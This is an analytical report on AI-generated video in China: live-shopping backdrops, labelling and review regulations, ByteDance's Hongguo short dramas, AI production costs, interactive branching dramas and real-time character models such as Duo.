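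TikTok began requiring users to disclose AI-generated content in March 2023, according to *As AI explodes on TikTok, its Chinese counterpart requires labels* (Capelouto, 2023). It now also bans "non-real-time verbal interaction such as AI-generated voices, audio recordings, or radio" in shopping streams, according to a rule quoted by Social Media Today. That would rule out a talking AI double of a presenter, but would still allow a person to speak in front of an AI-generated background.

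TikTok's rules are stricter for recorded shopping videos than for live streams. According to Net Influencer, TikTok requires creators to film recorded videos in a real place and show their face next to the physical product. A seller may therefore be able to use a generated mountain in a live stream, but not in a recorded advertisement for the same product.

### A tent in a generated storm

Suppose a seller on Douyin has pitched a tent in a studio. A viewer asks how it would look in bad weather, and the model turns the studio into a mountainside in heavy rain. The host crawls inside and stays dry, which is much more entertaining to watch than a tent in a plain studio.

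The altered video is not evidence that the tent is waterproof. The model draws rain running off the fabric because rain does that in videos of tents, and it could draw the same thing for a tent that leaks.

Suppose a viewer starts out 70% sure that the tent is waterproof. Bayes' rule gives how sure the viewer should be after seeing the host stay dry:

**P(waterproof | dry) = P(dry | waterproof) × P(waterproof) ÷ P(dry)**

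In the generated storm, the host stays dry whether or not the real tent leaks. P(dry | waterproof) and P(dry) are both 1, so the probability that the tent is waterproof is still 70%.

Now suppose the seller sprays the real tent with a hose for ten minutes, which is much less impressive to watch but does test the tent. If a waterproof tent stays dry inside 95% of the time and a leaky one 20% of the time, P(dry) is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.725. If the tent stays dry, the viewer should then be 92% sure it is waterproof (0.665 ÷ 0.725).

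A generated setting is more useful for showing how something looks, such as the tent's colour against a forest or a lamp at dusk. Even then, the model might draw the trees too small, making a two-person tent look big enough for a family. Decart's virtual fitting shows shoppers wearing clothes they haven't bought. It has a similar weakness, because a jacket that fits every shopper on screen gives them little help in choosing a size.

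The model may also alter the tent itself, for example by adding a pole or a deeper porch. It would be safer to leave the camera's picture of the tent untouched and generate only what surrounds it. The tent would then look dry in the rain, but buyers would see the tent they will receive.

These problems mostly disappear when nobody is selling what the video shows. 环球网 described a Douyin dance troupe performing in front of an LED screen that switches between a bamboo forest and a thunderstorm. Generated backdrops could give such a troupe more variety without misleading anyone.

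### Labels and backdrops under Chinese law

Sellers can already be fined for misleading live-stream backdrops, even without AI. A ceramics company put the name of Jingdezhen, a city famous for its porcelain, in its live-room background, profile and video tags, although its tableware came from elsewhere. The local regulator fined the company and confiscated income, for a total of 287,200 yuan, according to 郭 and 朱 (2026), in *5类主体纳入监管 AI主播须亮明身份！江西直播带货有了合规说明书*.

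The main national rules for shopping streams are the *直播电商监督管理办法* (Measures for the Supervision and Administration of Live-streaming E-commerce), which took effect on 1 February 2026. They forbid misleading claims about what a product can do, and specifically forbid using AI to spread them. They make no exception for labelled AI content, so labelling the storm "AI-generated" might not protect the tent seller.

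Several sets of rules deal with labels and AI presenters:

- The *人工智能生成合成内容标识办法*, China's labelling measures, date from March 2025 and took effect that September. They cover generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and provide for both labels that people can notice and hidden ones in the file's data.
- Under the live-commerce measures, a room that uses AI-generated images or video of people must keep reminding viewers that they are AI-generated. The room's operator is responsible if the avatar breaks the law, as a Shenzhen official confirmed in 深圳新闻网's *直播带货新规* (2026).
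- Rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI, but 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* notes an exemption for services such as customer support that don't involve a lasting emotional relationship. Most AI sellers would probably qualify. One that befriended lonely viewers might not, and 新华网's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026) lists a ban on using emotional manipulation to push people into unreasonable decisions.
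- In April 2026 the internet regulator proposed separate rules for digital humans. They would require a prominent "digital human" label and consent from anyone whose personal information goes into an avatar, according to GDN Online. The rules were still a draft in August, when 陈's *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* (2026) urged the government to put them into effect soon.
- Local requirements are coming too. Jiangxi province's guidance, which applies from 25 December 2026, asks for a continuous, prominent notice when a room uses an AI presenter. Shanghai's standard, from 1 January 2027, also requires clear labels, according to 星島日報's *上海推出全國首個電商直播品質標準* (2026).

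The live-commerce duty to keep reminding viewers concerns generated people, so it does not cover a real host in a generated storm. But the storm is a virtual scene under the labelling measures, so the seller should expect to label it.

The live-commerce measures require the operator to review backdrops and props before the broadcast, but the operator can't review a backdrop that the model will generate later in response to a comment. The seller could approve a short list of settings beforehand, such as forest, beach and light snow, and let viewers choose among them. That gives up some of the freedom that makes real-time generation attractive, but a shop needs far less freedom than a game. An operator who ignores the review duty faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if the case is serious or they refuse to correct the violation.

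Platforms must also keep a recording of each sale's broadcast for at least three years. When buyers all watch the same stream, one recording covers every sale. If Douyin instead gave each of 1,000 buyers a private six-hour stream showing the tent in a place they chose, it would have to store up to 6,000 hours of video instead of six.

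## Short dramas: Hongguo and production with AI

AI often generates everything on screen in short dramas, whereas in live streams it mostly supplies a background or a presenter. ByteDance's short-drama app, Hongguo (红果短剧), had 430 million users in September 2026, up from 356 million in May. Lucia (2026), in *Hongguo is booming. What does that mean for Douyin?*, cites QuestMobile for the September figure and notes that Hongguo had overtaken the Doubao chatbot as ByteDance's second-largest app, after Douyin.

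In an invented but typical short drama, a waitress is serving at her former boyfriend's wedding, and none of the guests know she owns the hotel. The groom's mother throws a glass of wine at her. The manager walks in with the deeds, and the episode ends before anyone reads them. Another 99 episodes follow, each about 90 seconds long. *State of Short Drama Apps 2026* (Kristianto, 2026) lists romance, revenge, family conflict and status reversal among the format's main genres, and this story combines all four.

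### How a series reaches viewers and earns money

Producers deliver finished episodes, and Hongguo's algorithm recommends them to viewers. The Peking University report *2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告* (张, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026) lists algorithmic distribution and feedback from viewing data among the causes of the industry's growth since 2022. Producers depend heavily on the algorithm because thousands of similar shows compete for the same recommendation slots, according to Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026).

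The money comes from several places:

- **Advertising.** People watch Hongguo free, with adverts. Producers get a share of the income, so their earnings depend on how much people watch.
- **Purchases.** Many apps, especially outside China, charge for episodes. InvestGame (2026) put purchases in short-drama apps at $2.98 billion in 2025.
- **Guarantees and prizes.** Hongguo's AI creation programme offers 3 million yuan in guaranteed funding, with up to 1 million for a single project, according to 闫 (2026), in *The rise of AI-generated micro-dramas*.

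ByteDance also has overseas apps, including PineDrama, one of three case studies in *February 2026*, a ranking of short-drama apps (Jacky, 2026). American users of ReelShort, a rival, averaged 35.7 minutes a day, compared with 24.8 for Netflix on phones. The comparison overstates ReelShort's lead because many people watch Netflix on a television, but 35.7 minutes is still enough for more than 20 episodes of the wedding drama.

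Most AI dramas lose money. The analytics firm DataEye treats 50 million views as the break-even point, and Xinhua reported that only 1.3% of AI short dramas reach it.

### How big the audience is

Chinese users spent 5% of their app time in July on Hongguo, according to QuestMobile figures in Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Short Drama Platform Hongguo Becomes China's Fourth-Largest App*. Only Douyin, WeChat and Douyin's Express Edition had larger shares. Micro-dramas as a whole reached nearly 700 million viewers in China in 2025, according to CCTV+'s *China's micro-drama market doubles in 2025, reaching nearly 700 million viewers* (2026).

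| Measure | Figure | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Hongguo's daily users, July 2026 | 168 million, up 107% in a year | QuestMobile |
| Monthly users of all short-drama channels, February 2026 | 718 million | QuestMobile |
| Monthly users of Hongguo's separate app for animated serials, February 2026 | More than 24 million | QuestMobile |
| Dramas released in China, January to October 2026 | About 550,000 | Head of the broadcasting regulator |
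| Market for AI short dramas, January to May 2026 | More than 22 billion yuan | DataEye |
| China's whole short-drama market, 2026 forecast | 200 billion yuan | 张 and colleagues |
| Worldwide revenue, 2026 forecast | $14 billion | Omdia |

The market figures clearly use different definitions, since the forecast for China alone is about $30 billion, twice Omdia's forecast for the world. DataEye's numbers are also odd, because its full-year forecast of 40 billion yuan for AI dramas would mean that monthly income falls by about 40% after May.

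The share of dramas made with AI is uncertain. The regulator's head put it at more than 94% for the first ten months, which would leave at most 33,000 made without it. But the China Netcasting Services Association, whose figures 闫 cited, counted 86,000 live-action dramas in the second quarter alone. One of the two sources may count filmed dramas with some AI effects as AI-made. By either count, most dramas released are now made with AI, though they may not account for most viewing.

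### Turning a script into 300 clips

Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* (2026) describes Qidian Interactive, a studio in Wuxi that moved further into AI after ByteDance released Seedance 2.0. Its staff use a platform called Yudian. Chen Hao, a former visual-effects specialist, built the first version in about a month.

1. **Script.** Someone types the word "script", and seconds later Yudian produces an outline based on online trends and popular dramas. A team leader checks it before the software goes on to dialogue.
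2. **Characters and props.** Artists design each person, place and object and save it in a library for later scenes. For one romance they tried several costumes on the heroine and adjusted her skin to look less artificial.
3. **Storyboard.** The team divides the scene into shots and positions people and objects in a 3D space, which gives the model a map of who stands where.
4. **Generation.** A prompt describes each shot second by second. One gave a man three seconds to roar and lunge for a pocket watch, and specified a 35mm lens.
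5. **Checking.** A separate model scores the project on more than ten criteria, including the strength of the cliffhanger and possible trouble with content review. On demanding projects, teams can spend hours or days refining what the model made almost instantly.

Seedance 2.5 has features for most of these steps. According to ByteDance Seed, a user can supply up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips at once as references. For the wedding, a studio might use 16 pictures of the four main characters, 14 of the hall and the costumes, and recordings of each character's voice. The model generates sound and picture together and uses the references to keep faces and voices the same from clip to clip.

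For the storyboard, the studio can supply a "clay render", a scene built from plain 3D models without textures. The render sets where people stand, how they move and what path the camera takes, and Seedance adds the faces, fabrics and light. The prompt can also specify timing, such as the wine leaving the glass in the fourth second. If the throw looks weak, the studio can change that moment and keep the rest, or keep the acting and change the camera angle. The studio could also film a real actress in front of a green screen and generate the wedding around her.

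字母榜 compared using older video models to drawing cards, because getting a good result from a prompt depended on luck. It found Seedance 2.5 more consistent. But ByteDance Seed acknowledges that complex movements can still look physically wrong and that scenes where several people interact can be unstable. Both problems make it difficult to generate a glass of wine flying across a crowded table.

At 90 seconds each, the 100 episodes last 150 minutes, which requires at least 300 clips of 30 seconds. Managing those clips is a large part of the job. In October, ByteDance's Jimeng opened a studio that combines scripts, characters, scenes, storyboards and video production, according to TechNode's *ByteDance launches AI studio for short-drama production* (2026).

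### One creator and 200,000 yuan

The science-fiction series *Guixu* came out in May 2026. Xinhua reported that one person with no formal film training made it for about 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). Xinhua did not name a source for that figure, which probably came from the creator. The table compares the series with two other AI productions.

| | *Guixu* | *Through the Classic of Mountains and Seas* | *Armed into the Song Dynasty* |
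|---|---|---|---|
| Team | One person | One person, using an AI animation agent | Six people |
| Length | 12 episodes of about 8 minutes | Short episodes, about 3 minutes each | 1,000 episodes of under 2 minutes |
| Time | Not reported | One month | Up to 100 episodes a week |
| Cost | About 200,000 yuan | Just over 10,000 yuan | Not reported |
| Response | 100 million views | 4.5 million likes for the top episode | 4 billion views, or 12 billion |
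| Reported by | Xinhua | 闫 | Xinhua and Lucia |

*Guixu* cost about 2,000 yuan in computing for each finished minute. At that rate, its 96 minutes would have cost about 192,000 yuan, almost the entire budget. The budget seems to exclude the creator's own time, and a few months' wages would raise the true cost noticeably. *Guixu* came out before Seedance 2.5, so its cost is only a rough guide to costs with the current model.

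Xinhua added that a comparable filmed production could cost up to 100 times more. *Guixu* is an extreme case because science fiction of this kind normally needs expensive sets and effects. For premium dramas in general, Xinhua put the cost of AI production at about a tenth of live action. The wedding drama needs only one hotel and simple props such as wine, so using AI would probably save less than it did for *Guixu*.

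The two totals for *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, a story about modern soldiers in medieval China, may come from counting different platforms. The show's success is a poor guide to how newcomers will do. Douyin Group's vice president, Li Liang, cited it when warning creators not to rush into AI dramas, because a hit like that takes experience and resources. Each new series also has far more competition now that production is cheap for everyone.

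### Fewer days on set

According to 张 and colleagues, short dramas directly employed about 690,000 people in China in 2025 for an estimated 36.85 million days of work, or about 53 days per person. Most of these people presumably moved between short jobs, so if demand fell, studios would offer them less work rather than dismiss them.

There are signs that this is happening. *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China's screen industry* (Li and Li, 2026) reports that many actors who benefited from the boom now find little work, and that some have changed profession. The World Internet Conference (2026) described AI as a challenge to the "vertical studios", clusters of cheap sets in smaller cities where crews film phone dramas quickly. Staff at one of these in Zhengzhou were already making dramas with AI in April.

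Some crew members have found work in AI production. Chen Hao told Sixth Tone, "I don't like AI, but I was forced to use it", after seeing one click sometimes beat two or three days of work. Ma Shuan, a lighting artist with nearly two decades in film, now works at Qidian too. But specialists like them are turning their skills into presets and prompts that others can use, and one executive wants every employee to be able to make a whole drama alone.

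AI has also let people make dramas who couldn't have raised the money for a film crew. The team behind *Armed into the Song Dynasty* includes a former ride-hailing driver and a delivery worker, and three people born after 2000 made the hit thriller *The Inverse Zone*. No good count exists of the jobs lost or gained. The industry releases 17 times as many dramas as last year, so it could employ far fewer people on each and still need many workers, but hardly any of the new work is for actors.

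### Why the usual drama doesn't need to respond

These savings all occur during production. A studio makes a file, and Hongguo sends the same file to every viewer. A faster model would help a director try out shots, but viewers wouldn't need one. Real-time generation is necessary only if the story has to respond to a viewer in ways the studio hasn't prepared for.

Most short dramas would gain little from letting viewers tell characters what to do. The wedding episode ends just before someone reads the deeds, and people watch the next one to see how the mother reacts. If viewers could tell the manager to read the deeds aloud, they would have much less reason to continue.

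Many viewers also don't want to do anything while they watch. Lucia describes short dramas as a way to fill time rather than save it. Someone on a crowded train can follow the wedding with one hand and half their attention, but would get tired of giving instructions. ByteDance is hiring a product manager for a television version of Hongguo, according to TechNode's *ByteDance job listing points to a TV version of Hongguo short dramas* (2026), so it seems to expect even more relaxed viewing.

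Quality would suffer too, because a real-time model can't throw away bad takes as a studio can. Suppose an episode has six shots and each attempt has a 50% chance of being good enough. With up to four attempts per shot, a studio gets all six right 68% of the time, since (1 − 0.5⁴)⁶ is 0.68. A real-time model gets only one attempt per shot, so its chance is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%.

The cost is also hard to justify. If a series costs 200,000 yuan and breaks even at 50 million views, its producer earns 0.004 yuan per view. At the start-up price of 36 yuan an hour used earlier, an individual stream of a two-minute episode costs 1.2 yuan, or 300 times as much. The comparison is rough because DataEye's benchmark covers series with many different budgets and the platform also earns something from each view. Even so, adverts alone would not come close to covering the cost of the stream.

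Cheap production already makes dramas more responsive to viewers, though more slowly than real-time video would. Xinhua noted that viewers' feedback helps creators refine later episodes, and a team that makes 100 episodes a week can act on it within days. If viewers love the hotel manager, the writers can give the manager a bigger part the next week. Every viewer still gets the same story, and the writers keep control of the cliffhangers.

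### A fan who wants to be at the wedding

The best argument for real-time drama is that fans may want to take part in their favourite scenes. Someone who has watched all 100 episodes may want to sit at the next table, warn the waitress, or see her throw the wine back. People already write new endings for stories they love, and many would probably enjoy acting one out. Fans watch passively now, but that is weak evidence against this because Hongguo's ordinary episodes give them no alternative.

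A scene requested by a fan would suit the technology better than a whole series. It lasts a minute or two, so drift has little time to develop. The fan already knows the characters, and the finished series supplies plenty of reference pictures and voices. Having asked for the scene, the fan may also forgive small visual errors, such as a strange-looking glass.

Selling scenes that viewers generate would make financial sense for hits in particular. Few series make money, so a producer with a hit has good reason to sell more to its fans instead of risking money on a new series. If 1% of Hongguo's daily users each generated one two-minute scene, they would make 1.68 million scenes a day, which would cost about 2 million yuan. ByteDance could charge 3 yuan for each scene or include a few in a subscription.

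A studio could film or generate the most popular alternatives beforehand and let viewers choose, so real-time generation is worth paying for only when fans ask for things nobody predicted. It looks like a good extra for perhaps a few dozen hits, but an unnecessary expense for the hundreds of thousands of other series.

### Reviewing a scene that does not exist yet

China's first regulation specifically for short dramas took effect on 1 September 2026. 新京报's *《微短剧发展管理办法》公布 9月1日起施行* (2026) gives its text. The regulation covers series with episodes of under 20 minutes, and each series must pass review before broadcast. Who reviews it depends on its subject and budget, and the regulator set out the thresholds in a notice of 17 August.

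| Class | Filmed drama | AI drama | Who reviews the finished episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 million yuan or more | 800,000 yuan or more | Provincial or national officials, who issue a licence |
| Two | 1 million to 3 million yuan | 300,000 to 800,000 yuan | Provincial or national officials, who issue an approval |
| Three | Under 1 million yuan | Under 300,000 yuan | The platform, which gives the series a number |

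Dramas about politics, the military, religion, policing and other sensitive subjects belong to class one whatever they cost. Producers of class-one dramas must also register their plans before production starts.

The cost thresholds for reviewing AI dramas are roughly a third or a quarter of those for filmed ones. If making a drama with AI costs only a tenth as much as filming it, many AI dramas will still get a lighter review than a filmed version would. At *Guixu*'s rate of 2,000 yuan a minute, the 150-minute wedding drama would cost 300,000 yuan, just enough to put it in class two. A cheaper version would need only Hongguo's approval.

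AI dramas also need a label on every episode, and anyone whose face or voice appears in AI content must have given explicit consent. In November the regulator began a two-month campaign against shoddy, vulgar and formulaic dramas. An earlier campaign against harmful animated series ran until March (CRI, 2025).

A scene that a model generates during viewing doesn't fit this system. Officials have up to 20 days to decide on a class-one drama. In its measures to support AI dramas, Shanghai promises an answer on an ordinary finished drama within five working days, which is fast for a regulator but far too slow for a scene generated while someone watches. Class-one and class-two dramas must also go out exactly as approved. A viewer might change a main character's role and the overall direction of the story within a minute, but a producer who makes either change to a registered class-one drama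 has to register it again.

ByteDance might argue that the rules don't cover a private scene, because they apply to dramas broadcast to the public. The rules are also lighter for short, non-professional videos that resemble dramas. Platforms must monitor these videos and deal with problems, but the videos don't need a number beforehand. A fan's own scene could plausibly fall into this category. However, it would use characters from a professional series and a model that ByteDance runs, so officials could easily disagree, especially if fans shared their scenes.

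Checking every scene by hand would be impractical. Watching 1.68 million two-minute scenes a day would take 56,000 hours, or 7,000 reviewers working eight hours each. An automatic filter that was right 99.9% of the time would still make 1,680 mistakes a day. The regulator could instead approve a scene's characters, places and limits in advance and hold Hongguo responsible for the rest, but the current rules provide for reviewing finished episodes.

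### Hollywood's complaint about Seedance

The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter in February 2026 over its AI video and image tools. According to The Next Web's *ByteDance unveils Seedance 2.5, a 30-second native 4K AI video model*, pressure from Hollywood delayed the previous version of Seedance for weeks.

ByteDance and the MPA reached an agreement on 17 August. It covers Seedance and the image model Seedream, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026). It also covers TikTok, the video editor CapCut and the generation tool Dreamina, according to Begeek's *ByteDance apaise Hollywood dans la bataille autour de l’IA générative* (2026). Sunil's *Hollywood strikes copyright deal with ByteDance over AI tools* (2026) described the agreement's aim as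 stronger copyright safeguards, and TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) reported that ByteDance had added new safeguards to Seedance.

The dispute has calmed, but Begeek reported that court battles over copyright were continuing. The agreement is a memorandum of understanding (Chen, 2026, *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs*), and such documents often record intentions rather than enforceable duties. Safeguards on what Seedance produces also don't settle what ByteDance may use for training. In October, MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) reported that a separate lawsuit could go ahead. The suit alleges that ByteDance wrongly scraped YouTube videos to train models such as MagicVideo.

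Drama producers can avoid most of the trouble by inventing their characters or using very old ones. *Through the Classic of Mountains and Seas* stars the Monkey King, from a 16th-century novel. But checks meant to stop deepfakes can also block an invented face that looks real. Cloudflare's documentation for Seedance 2.5 describes a workaround in which a producer sends pictures of an AI character through ByteDance's library of trusted virtual avatars before generating the video.

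A fan in the wedding scene is harder to control than a producer, and might ask for a famous superhero to burst through the doors. A filter can block the name, but the fan can describe the costume instead. ByteDance can check an ordinary clip before anyone sees it, but a real-time model would show the superhero within a fraction of a second. ByteDance could delay the video by a second or two while a filter checks it, which a fan watching a drama would probably accept.

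## Interactive dramas: from filmed branches to generated scenes

Viewers can already change the course of some dramas, because studios film several versions of what happens next. At each decision, the video pauses and offers options, such as firing a gun or lowering it. The app then plays the video file for the option the viewer picks. The idea goes back at least to an experimental film of 1967, according to *AI互动影游，剃头挑子一头热？* (2026), an article by the Chinese entertainment-industry publication 娱乐硬糖.

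The Chinese industry uses two names for the format. Interactive dramas (互动剧) offer light choices, while interactive film games (互动影游) give the player more to do and sell mainly on the online computer game store Steam.

### A palace drama that sold five million copies

*Road to Empress* (盛世天下), from 2025, is China's biggest recent success in interactive drama. The player makes decisions for a woman at the imperial court, who may end up ruling as emperor. An ordinary palace drama shows one decision and its result at each turning point, while *Road to Empress* also shows what she would have gained and lost by choosing differently. Viewers can skip the versions that don't interest them.

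The series has sold more than five million copies, and a new chapter sold over a million in five days, according to CFi.CN's *AI互动影游爆发在即* (2026). 娱乐硬糖 mentions a rumoured total of six million, with only some of those sold through Steam because Tencent published the series on every platform. If the average price were 40 yuan, a figure chosen only for illustration, five million copies would bring in 200 million yuan before the stores' share. That is a thousand times the budget of *Guixu*, the science-fiction series that one person made with AI.

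Few interactive dramas do nearly as well. 娱乐硬糖 estimated that about 90% of projects lose money, and argued that even the hits owed little to letting people choose. It credited the success of *Love Is All Around* (2023) to giving men a filmed romance designed entirely for them when almost nothing like it existed. *Road to Empress* offered palace intrigue, which the authorities have restricted for years, and an ending that long television dramas haven't dared to film. By 娱乐硬糖's account, only *The Invisible Guardian*, an early hit on Steam, succeeded mainly because people could choose.

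The argument isn't conclusive, because a rare subject is easy to find in any hit after the fact. But many studios copied *Love Is All Around*, including its choices, and most of the copies failed, so choices alone clearly don't sell a drama.

CFi.CN puts the Chinese market at about 1.5 billion yuan in 2025 and more than 1.8 billion in 2026, which is less than 1% of the forecast for short dramas. Another estimate, for the worldwide market, is much larger, at over $2.3 billion in 2026. CFi.CN's *字节跳动AGI+PICO双轮驱动 传媒新体验加速落地* (2026) credits this estimate to DataEye, but takes it from an unnamed institution's research note and does not explain which products it includes. A worldwide market eight or nine times the size of the Chinese one is possible if the estimate includes expensive story games such as *Detroit: Become Human*, but it would then be a poor guide to the market for dramas on phones.

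China's video platforms first rushed into interactive dramas around 2019 but soon dropped them, despite one forecast that the format would pass 100 million users in 2020.

### What ByteDance has tried

ByteDance's own experiments began early in 2026. AI价值官 (2026), in *字节、腾讯、快手同时提速，互动内容离爆发还有多远？*, gives most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What ByteDance did |
|---|---|
| February or March | Tested a few AI interactive dramas in its reading app Fanqie Novel and on Douyin |
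| July | Tested Interactive Space on Douyin, where users create and share interactive content |
| 20 September | Released ICG Studio, a tool in Jianying for making interactive film games with AI |
| 22 September | Opened an interactive-drama section in Douyin's mini-game channel |
| 19 October | Invited outside studios to develop, finance and distribute interactive dramas with it |

In September Douyin also began turning popular AI dramas into interactive versions, including *Guixu* and *Zero Archive* (零号档案). This is a cheap way to start because the characters, settings and audience already exist. Douyin has offered studios guarantees of up to 200,000 yuan for exclusive works, plus an extra 30% to 50% of revenue. The maximum guarantee would have covered the reported budget of the original *Guixu*, though an interactive version needs more scenes.

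These dramas play clips the studio has already made, so none of them needs a real-time model. They do give an early but not very encouraging indication of demand. Some viewers found the format fresh at first, but then complained that many choices had only one right answer and that a wrong answer killed the character.

娱乐硬糖 pointed out that Douyin's numbers are hard to interpret, since people may have come for the choices, for a story they already knew, or because the algorithm kept recommending it. Rivals have done poorly too. On Tianma, a new app from the games company NetEase, even the most popular interactive works had fewer than 100 likes.

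AI has made the problem worse because people who have talked to Doubao know that a computer can respond to anything they say, so a menu with two options now feels old-fashioned. But AI has also made the format cheaper to produce. A team of 20 made *不问凡尘*, an entirely AI-generated interactive film game, in about a year, and it sold nearly 300,000 copies in three weeks.

### 2,047 scenes for an 11-minute story

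Suppose the wedding drama from earlier gives the viewer ten decisions in a row, each with two options, and no two paths ever meet. Everyone sees the same opening scene. The first decision leads to two possible scenes, the second to four, and the tenth to 1,024. The studio has to make

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 scenes.

At one minute each, that is about 34 hours of film. One viewer sees 11 minutes of it, or about half of 1%.

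Writers avoid this by bringing the paths back together. Youxichaguan describes a structure called "branch and bottleneck", which complex role-playing games often use. Players take different routes through part of the story, then all reach the same important event. The waitress might throw the wine back or walk out to the kitchen, but either way the manager arrives with the deeds to the hotel.

If there are *n* decisions and the paths merge after every *m* of them, the number of scenes is

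1 + (*n* ÷ *m*) × (2^(*m*+1) − 2).

The table applies this to the ten decisions. For the cost, it uses the roughly 2,000 yuan a minute that *Guixu* spent on computing.

| When the paths merge | Scenes | Total length | Share one viewer sees | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2,047 | 34 hours | 0.5% | 4.1 million yuan |
| After every five decisions | 125 | 2 hours 5 minutes | 9% | 250,000 yuan |
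| After every two decisions | 31 | 31 minutes | 35% | 62,000 yuan |
| After every decision | 21 | 21 minutes | 52% | 42,000 yuan |

In the cheapest version, choices matter least because each affects only the next minute. A good solution is to record each choice and use it later. If the waitress threw the wine back, the program stores that fact and shows the groom's mother in a stained dress when the manager reads the deeds. This takes one alternative shot instead of a new branch.

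A real-time model would generate only the 11 minutes that each viewer watches, which would cost 6.6 yuan at the price of 36 yuan an hour used earlier. Generating on demand is cheaper than making all 2,047 scenes beforehand until the drama has had about 620,000 viewings. But if the paths merge after every decision, there are only 21 scenes, and making them all beforehand becomes cheaper after about 6,400 viewings, which a successful drama would pass within hours.

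The saving therefore depends on the story having far more paths than a studio could make. Someone would still have to check that those paths were worth watching. An editor could watch all 1,024 versions of the ten-decision wedding in about 188 hours, or nearly five working weeks, but could not check every version if viewers can say whatever they like.

Some of what viewers say will ruin the story. For example, a viewer might persuade everyone at the wedding to apologise in the second minute, and the model could then keep generating attractive pictures of a party where nothing happens.

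### A plan for the wedding

If a fan enters the wedding as the waitress's friend and can talk to anyone there, the program needs a plan that covers the main events and what each character wants and knows. Whenever the fan says something, a language model can compare the situation with the plan and choose what the characters should try next. For example, it might bring the manager in early if the fan spends three minutes chatting to the pastry chef. Google's Genie 4 already uses a language model to break an event into steps, though timing an event well is harder than making it happen.

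The plan also has to work if the fan tries to spoil it. The fan may tell the groom's mother right away who owns the hotel. She could laugh and refuse to believe it, which would make the later scene even better because she had been warned. If the fan asks to see the deeds, they should be out of reach, perhaps in the manager's car. An author has to think of such details in advance or give the model good enough rules to invent them.

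### Characters who listen

ByteDance already has a model that can hold the conversation. It launched SeedRealtime on 5 August 2026 and made it available in the Doubao app, TechNode reported. The model is "full-duplex", meaning it can listen, watch and speak at the same time. Older systems use separate programs to recognise words, write an answer and read it aloud. They often wait for a silence before answering, so they may interrupt someone who has only paused to think.

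ByteDance's *SeedRealtime Audio-Visual Full-Duplex LLM Released* (2026) reports that human testers found half as many problems with conversational timing in SeedRealtime as in the older kind of system. The company's demonstrations include several skills that a wedding guest would need. In one, SeedRealtime keeps track of who said what among four friends at dinner. In another, at a noisy airport, it ignores a passing remark about a flight, then answers a direct question about the flight using a departure board that is no longer in view.

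ByteDance presents SeedRealtime as an assistant, however, and a good assistant's habits would be wrong for a villain. It corrects people who are about to make a mistake with their coffee and offers help before they ask. A villain like the groom's mother has to lie, hold a grudge and refuse reasonable requests. A prompt can instruct a model to behave this way, but the model also has to stay in character when the fan is charming or upset, which ByteDance's examples don't test. SeedRealtime also provides only the conversation, so another model would have to generate the mother's face.

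Duo v1, a research model released in November 2026 by Ant Group and the company 西湖心辰 (Westlake Xinchen), generates both. Sina's *两个世界彻底「连上了」！全新世界模型Duo v1开启实时交互* (2026) describes demonstrations in which a user holds a bottle of water towards the screen and the character reaches out and takes it. When the two talk about Hangzhou's West Lake, the daytime scene behind the character gradually becomes the lake at night.

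According to *Duo* (Cao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), the model handles a conversation in slices of 17 frames, or about 0.71 seconds. For each slice, a part called Intent uses what the user has said and shown so far to decide whether to speak or wait. It passes the decision to a second part, Realization, which generates the character's voice and picture together.

Teaching the model when to speak was difficult. Most slices contain no new speech from the character, so a model that copies its training data can learn never to speak. The researchers had to rebalance the examples to prevent this. They also trained Intent on histories with missing or repeated text so that it could recover after a bad reply.

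Computing and sending the reply takes 0.33 to 0.65 seconds. Decoding the first pictures adds 0.03 seconds, and the model may have to wait up to 0.71 seconds for the current slice to finish. The total delay is about 0.4 to 1.4 seconds. A one-second pause could pass for hesitation in a tense scene, but it would slow down a quarrel.

### Eight misses in thirty

Cao and colleagues tested Duo on 30 live exchanges. Each reply had to pass six yes-or-no checks.

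| Check | Replies that passed |
|---|---|
| Right language | 30 of 30 |
| Clear speech | 30 of 30 |
| Same face and body throughout | 30 of 30 |
| Emotion in the voice matches the face | 29 of 30 |
| Lips match the speech | 27 of 30 |
| Reply answers what the user said and showed | 22 of 30 |

Duo did very well on pictures and voices, and its weakest result was on understanding. In one exchange, a user sitting indoors complained about their luck because it had started to rain just after they unlocked a shared bike. Duo took this as a request for advice and suggested not riding yet. It also had trouble with jokes and odd remarks.

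These mistakes would do more damage in a drama than in an assistant, because characters often don't mean what they say. "What a lovely dress" may be an insult at this wedding. Duo's score suggests that the groom's mother would miss the point in two or three of every ten exchanges with the fan. The developers ran the test themselves, and with only 30 cases, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 56% and 86%. They said longer sessions and recovery from misunderstandings still need broader testing.

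Duo runs on a server with eight chips. If each costs 36 yuan an hour, as assumed before, a two-minute scene would cost 9.6 yuan, eight times the earlier estimate. Fans might pay that for a scene with a favourite character.

A suitable setting can make the task easier. *Whispers from the Star*, a game from a company founded by Cai Haoyu, a co-founder of the games company miHoYo, has a single main character, Stella, a student stranded on an alien planet. The player is her only contact and talks to her by voice, text or video (TechNode, 2025). The story can go in many directions, but the player can't wander around the planet or interrupt a conversation between other characters.

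The wedding could work the same way. The waitress could make a video call from the hotel kitchen and ask the fan what to do. The model would need to generate only one face and one room, and the fan would already be holding a phone. A call like this is a much more realistic first product for ByteDance than a whole wedding party.

### Promises and tablecloths

In a drama, the model also has to keep track of what people have said. Duo's Intent part keeps only a moving window of the conversation, and Realization periodically clears its stored pictures and sound but keeps a reference image of the character. The character's face can therefore stay the same after the model has lost an event from an earlier scene. If the fan promised in the first minute to keep the hotel's ownership secret, the model might eventually lose that promise.

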